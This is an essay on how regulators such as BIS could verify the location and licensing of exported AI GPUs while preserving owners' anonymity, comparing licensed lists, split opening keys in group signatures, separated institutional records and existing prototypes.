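In the Malaysian case, BIS would know that the 10 GPUs abroad are licensed, and the operator could not replace the missing GPUs with unlicensed ones. BIS still would not know which GPUs had moved or stopped responding. If an owner reports retiring a GPU, BIS can delete that GPU's hash and publish a new root. The remaining GPUs then need some updated hashes, which anyone with the list can calculate.

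Whoever controls the list could use it to identify a chip. BIS could ask a GPU to prove that it is in one half of the list, then in half of that half, and ten such questions would single it out. The firmware therefore has to reject short lists, and all GPUs have to receive the same list. An operator with eight licensed GPUs would have little anonymity unless BIS merged the operator's list with others, for example by using one list for each country.

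### Splitting the key that reveals identities

To trace the 10 GPUs abroad, BIS needs a way to lift their anonymity. A group signature provides one through its private opening key. Five institutions could hold shares of that key, so that any three could open a signature, while two together would learn nothing. For GPUs in Malaysia, the five could be:

- BIS
- a US court
- Malaysia's trade ministry
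- a technical institute in a neutral country
- an auditor that the operators choose

The two American institutions would need help from at least one of the other three to open a signature. But those three could open signatures without them, or block a request by refusing together.

Shamir's secret sharing, a common way to split a key, works because three points determine a quadratic curve, while two points leave every possible key equally likely. Suppose the key is 4, the curve is 4 + *z* + *z*², and the arithmetic is modulo 11. The five institutions receive the values at *z* = 1 to 5, which are 6, 10, 5, 2 and 1. Institutions 1, 3 and 5 could recover the key by multiplying their shares by the fixed weights 6, 7 and 10 and adding the results. This gives 36 + 35 + 10 = 81, which equals the key, 4, modulo 11.

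They should never actually do this, because anyone who saw the key could open every signature. They can instead open one reply without rebuilding the key. In this example, the GPU's identifier is 6, the public opening key is 2⁴ = 16, and the arithmetic on messages is modulo 23:

1. The GPU picks the random number 3. It sends 2³ = 8 and 6 × 16³, which becomes 12.
2. The three institutions raise the 8 to the power of their shares. They get 8⁶, which becomes 13, 8⁵, which becomes 16, and 8¹ = 8.
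3. They combine these results with the same weights. 13⁶ × 16⁷ × 8¹⁰ becomes 2.
4. They divide 12 by 2 and get 6, the GPU's identifier.

The institutions should also generate their shares jointly, because anyone who split a finished key would have seen the whole key. In *Efficient Distributed Tag-Based Encryption and its Application to Group Signatures*, Ghadafi describes a version in which every manager must take part in tracing but the managers don't need to interact. He adds that a version needing only some of the managers follows easily. Requiring all five institutions gives owners more protection, but one lost share or one refusal would make tracing impossible.

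In the Malaysian case, three institutions open one reply from each of the 10 GPUs abroad and look up the identifiers in the sales records. If all the GPUs also send monthly pseudonyms, the institutions can trace the 40 silent GPUs by opening a reply that each sent before 15 January. They then open 50 replies, and the other 950 GPUs stay anonymous. If the 40 GPUs had gone silent between two audit periods, nobody could tell which old replies came from them. The institutions would have to open a current reply from each of the 960 GPUs still answering and compare the results with the licensed list.

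Investigators may also want to know where a suspect GPU was in earlier months. With ordinary group signatures, they would have to open every GPU's replies to find the suspect's, or 720,000 replies per 30-day month. Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung, in *Traceable Signatures*, propose a scheme that avoids this. The group manager releases a secret that investigators can use to pick out one suspect's signatures from all the others without identifying anyone else. A signer can also prove that a signature is its own, so an operator could show that a GPU under suspicion had answered from the right place.

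Someone who seizes or copies one or two shares learns nothing from them, but a thief who secretly copies three can open every stored reply made under that key. Nobody would notice, because the work happens on the thief's own computer. The thief would learn which GPU answered and when, but not what it was computing. Hourly checks of 1,000 GPUs produce 8.76 million replies a year. The institutions could limit the damage by creating a new key each month and destroying the old shares.

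A dishonest opener might also be able to invent chips. *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig, 2025) constructs a scheme that meets the usual security definitions but lets a malicious opener make valid signatures that belong to no real member, even when the issuer is honest. A bribed opener could then make signatures for 40 nonexistent GPUs to cover for the missing ones. The paper also includes a scheme with extra guarantees that prevent this, but a regulator would need to ask for those guarantees explicitly.

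### Dividing the information between institutions

A regulator could also use much simpler cryptography and rely on keeping records separate. In this design, Nvidia certifies each GPU's key, an independent body checks the replies, and only BIS holds the registry that matches certificates to buyers. The independent body's role resembles that of the third party that CSET proposes to run the landmarks.

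In January, the independent body sees at once which 40 certificates have stopped responding and which 10 are responding from abroad. It sends those 50 certificates to BIS, which looks up the buyer. BIS receives nothing about the other 950, but the independent body can follow all 1,000 GPUs for as long as their certificates last.

Nvidia is the weak point, because it issued the certificates and sold the GPUs. It would have to give BIS the table that links certificates to GPUs and delete its own copy, and an outsider could not easily confirm the deletion. If Nvidia kept the table, it could track every GPU by colluding with the independent body.

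A credential system for American cars shows how to rely less on deletion. The cars broadcast their position and speed up to ten times a second, and other cars need to know that the messages are genuine. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe a design in which at least two organisations must collude to track a car:

- A registration authority knows which car is asking for certificates but cannot read them, because they come back encrypted for the car.
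- A certificate authority signs the certificates but does not know which car will get them, because the registration authority shuffles requests from many cars.
- A proxy hides the cars' network addresses.
- Two linkage authorities each supply part of a value in every certificate, so neither can link a car's certificates alone. Revoking a car does not expose the certificates it used before it started misbehaving.

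The designers planned for 300 billion certificates a year for 300 million vehicles, far more than AI chips would need. Each car would have at least 20 valid certificates every week and switch between them. A GPU should have only one valid certificate at a time, because 50 GPUs with 20 each could pose as 1,000 GPUs, which is known as a Sybil attack. Brecht and colleagues recognised this risk but accepted it to save storage in the cars.

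The institutions may be harder to set up than the cryptography. *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report by the connected-car association 5GAA, found that the US and Canada still had no common policy for running the car system. Several providers had written incomplete policies of their own, and commercial incentives had not made those policies consistent. The European Union avoided this by setting central rules that outside auditors can check. For chips, IAPS suggests that BIS could accredit independent auditors, but notes that no accreditation system exists.

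### What each design depends on

| Design | Who must be trusted | Collusion that breaks it | What a copied opening key exposes | What the GPUs need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly pseudonyms | The firmware, to reject overlong scopes | Auditors who use the same scope can link replies within it | There is no such key | New firmware |
| Licensed list | The firmware, to reject short lists, and BIS, to give every GPU the same list | BIS and a firmware supplier willing to accept short lists | There is no such key | New firmware |
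| Split opening key | At least three of the five institutions, to refuse improper requests | Any three of the five | Every stored reply under that key, if the thief has three shares | New firmware |
| Separate institutions | Nvidia, the independent body and BIS, to keep their records apart | The independent body with BIS, or with Nvidia if it kept its sales table | There is no such key, but somebody who copied the registry and the verification records could trace every GPU | Nothing new with today's certificates, or new firmware for weekly ones |

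Nvidia would have to write the new firmware, but the first three designs may not need new hardware, because GPUs could probably enrol with their existing device identity keys.

All four fail if smugglers can extract keys from the chips, whether or not the signatures are anonymous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a "substantial" but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

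Closing that gap may require new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor", ideally open-source. These processors could combine detailed claims from many chips into a general one, such as a claim that a training run stayed below a compute limit. They could in principle also count the GPUs at a site and send BIS only the signed total, so no pseudonyms would leave the site. The proposal allows anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states to set the processor's rules, so governments could share control much as they would share an opening key.

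### Why only a list can identify a silent chip

A GPU that stops answering sends no signature, certificate or network address. If BIS has no record of how many GPUs to expect, it can't tell from 960 replies that any are missing. If it knows only that the licence covers 1,000, it can conclude that 40 are missing. To identify those 40, it needs a list of all 1,000 and a way to cross off the ones that answered.

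BIS can easily cross GPUs off its list if they reply with device certificates. If the replies are anonymous, it needs help from the institutions that can open them or cooperation from the operator. BIS could make cooperation a condition of the licence, so that a gap of more than, say, 20 GPUs would trigger an inspection. The inspector would read the serial numbers of the 950 GPUs at the site, which would leave 50 on the list that had moved or gone silent. BIS could then use the opened replies from the 10 abroad to identify the 40 silent ones.

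The list must be kept up to date. CNAS (2025) recommends that BIS require notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. IAPS also proposes that owners report when they sell a chip or take it out of service. Without such reports, BIS could not tell a broken GPU from a smuggled one, even if it knew the serial number.

Anonymity therefore hinders tracing most when a chip stops attesting between audit periods, or when investigators want its history over many months. It makes little difference when police have seized a GPU and can read its serial number, or when BIS only needs to know how many chips are missing.

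### What researchers have built

The closest prototype for GPUs is *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), which collects performance data rather than checking licences. Developed by a team that includes Nvidia staff, it aims to let chip designers learn how customers use GPUs without learning what any one customer runs. Each GPU sends encrypted statistics to an independent server, which can add up the numbers from many GPUs but cannot read them. The server passes on only the totals, which the designer decrypts. The designer could also decrypt individual reports if the server passed them on, so the design assumes that the two do not collude.

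The researchers tested the system on 32 A100 GPUs and simulated 100,000. It slowed applications by an average of 0.045%, and they estimated that the independent server would cost about six cents per GPU per year. These results suggest that dividing information between two organisations can be cheap. But the researchers assume that everyone follows the protocol, which a smuggler would not. McDougall and colleagues suggest that GPUs could sign their reports to prove they are genuine, using either a device key, as the H100 can, or an anonymous scheme such as EPID. The device key would let the server link each GPU's reports, so only the anonymous scheme would preserve the system's privacy.

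Penrose hides network addresses by sending data through Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers. Tor would be too slow for location checks. In the team's test, 30% of requests through Tor took two seconds or more, and even a one-second round trip would be consistent with a distance of up to 100,000 km, more than twice the Earth's circumference. A landmark that times a GPU's replies needs a fairly direct connection, which will usually reveal the site's network address to the landmark.

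Other parts exist separately. An early version of the car credential system ran in a US field trial, and there is an open-source DAA library for TPMs. Darzi and Yavuz found that SLAP produced location proofs two to four times as fast as earlier schemes, but they designed it for radio devices. None of these projects combines a licensed list, a count and a split opening key on a GPU.

### Certificates or anonymity

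BIS could start using plain device certificates much sooner than any of the anonymous schemes. The location system that IAPS outlines already relies on certificates that chips receive in the factory. A registry could link each location reading to a chip's whole ownership history. Certificates would also expose a copied key that appeared in two countries months apart, whereas monthly pseudonyms would reveal it only if both copies answered in the same month.

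Anonymity would also hide little from BIS in this case. To get a licence, the Malaysian operator has already told BIS who it is, where its site is and how many GPUs it wants. The landmarks also receive the site's network address. Anonymity would hide only which of the 1,000 GPUs sent each reply.

Some ways to limit what the government sees need no new cryptography. If companies ran the checks and reported only confirmed diversions, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects, BIS would hear about the 50 GPUs but not the 950. The company running the checks would still know about all of them.

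The case for anonymity rests on those 950 GPUs, which never left the site. With certificates, a year of hourly checks would produce about 8.3 million records of them. Investigators would have no use for most of these records, but a thief, a competitor or a later government might. A company that promised to delete them might break its promise, or a court could order it to keep them. If the replies never identified the GPUs, there would be much less to steal or hand over.

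This protection matters more for GPUs that are resold. A permanent certificate would let a verifier follow a GPU from a Malaysian cloud company to a buyer in Indonesia and then to a third owner, even if each sale were legal. With monthly pseudonyms and a split opening key, the verifier would lose track of the GPU at the end of each month, but three of the five institutions could still trace it if it turned up in China.

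Owners would have to trust Nvidia's closed firmware to carry out the scheme correctly, and a faulty or malicious version could leak the identity it was supposed to encrypt. Tenants could still recognise a GPU by its timing. Outsiders could check more of the system if the part that signs replies had an open design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a recommendation to build guarantee processors from open-source designs, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that the public can audit how they verify chips.
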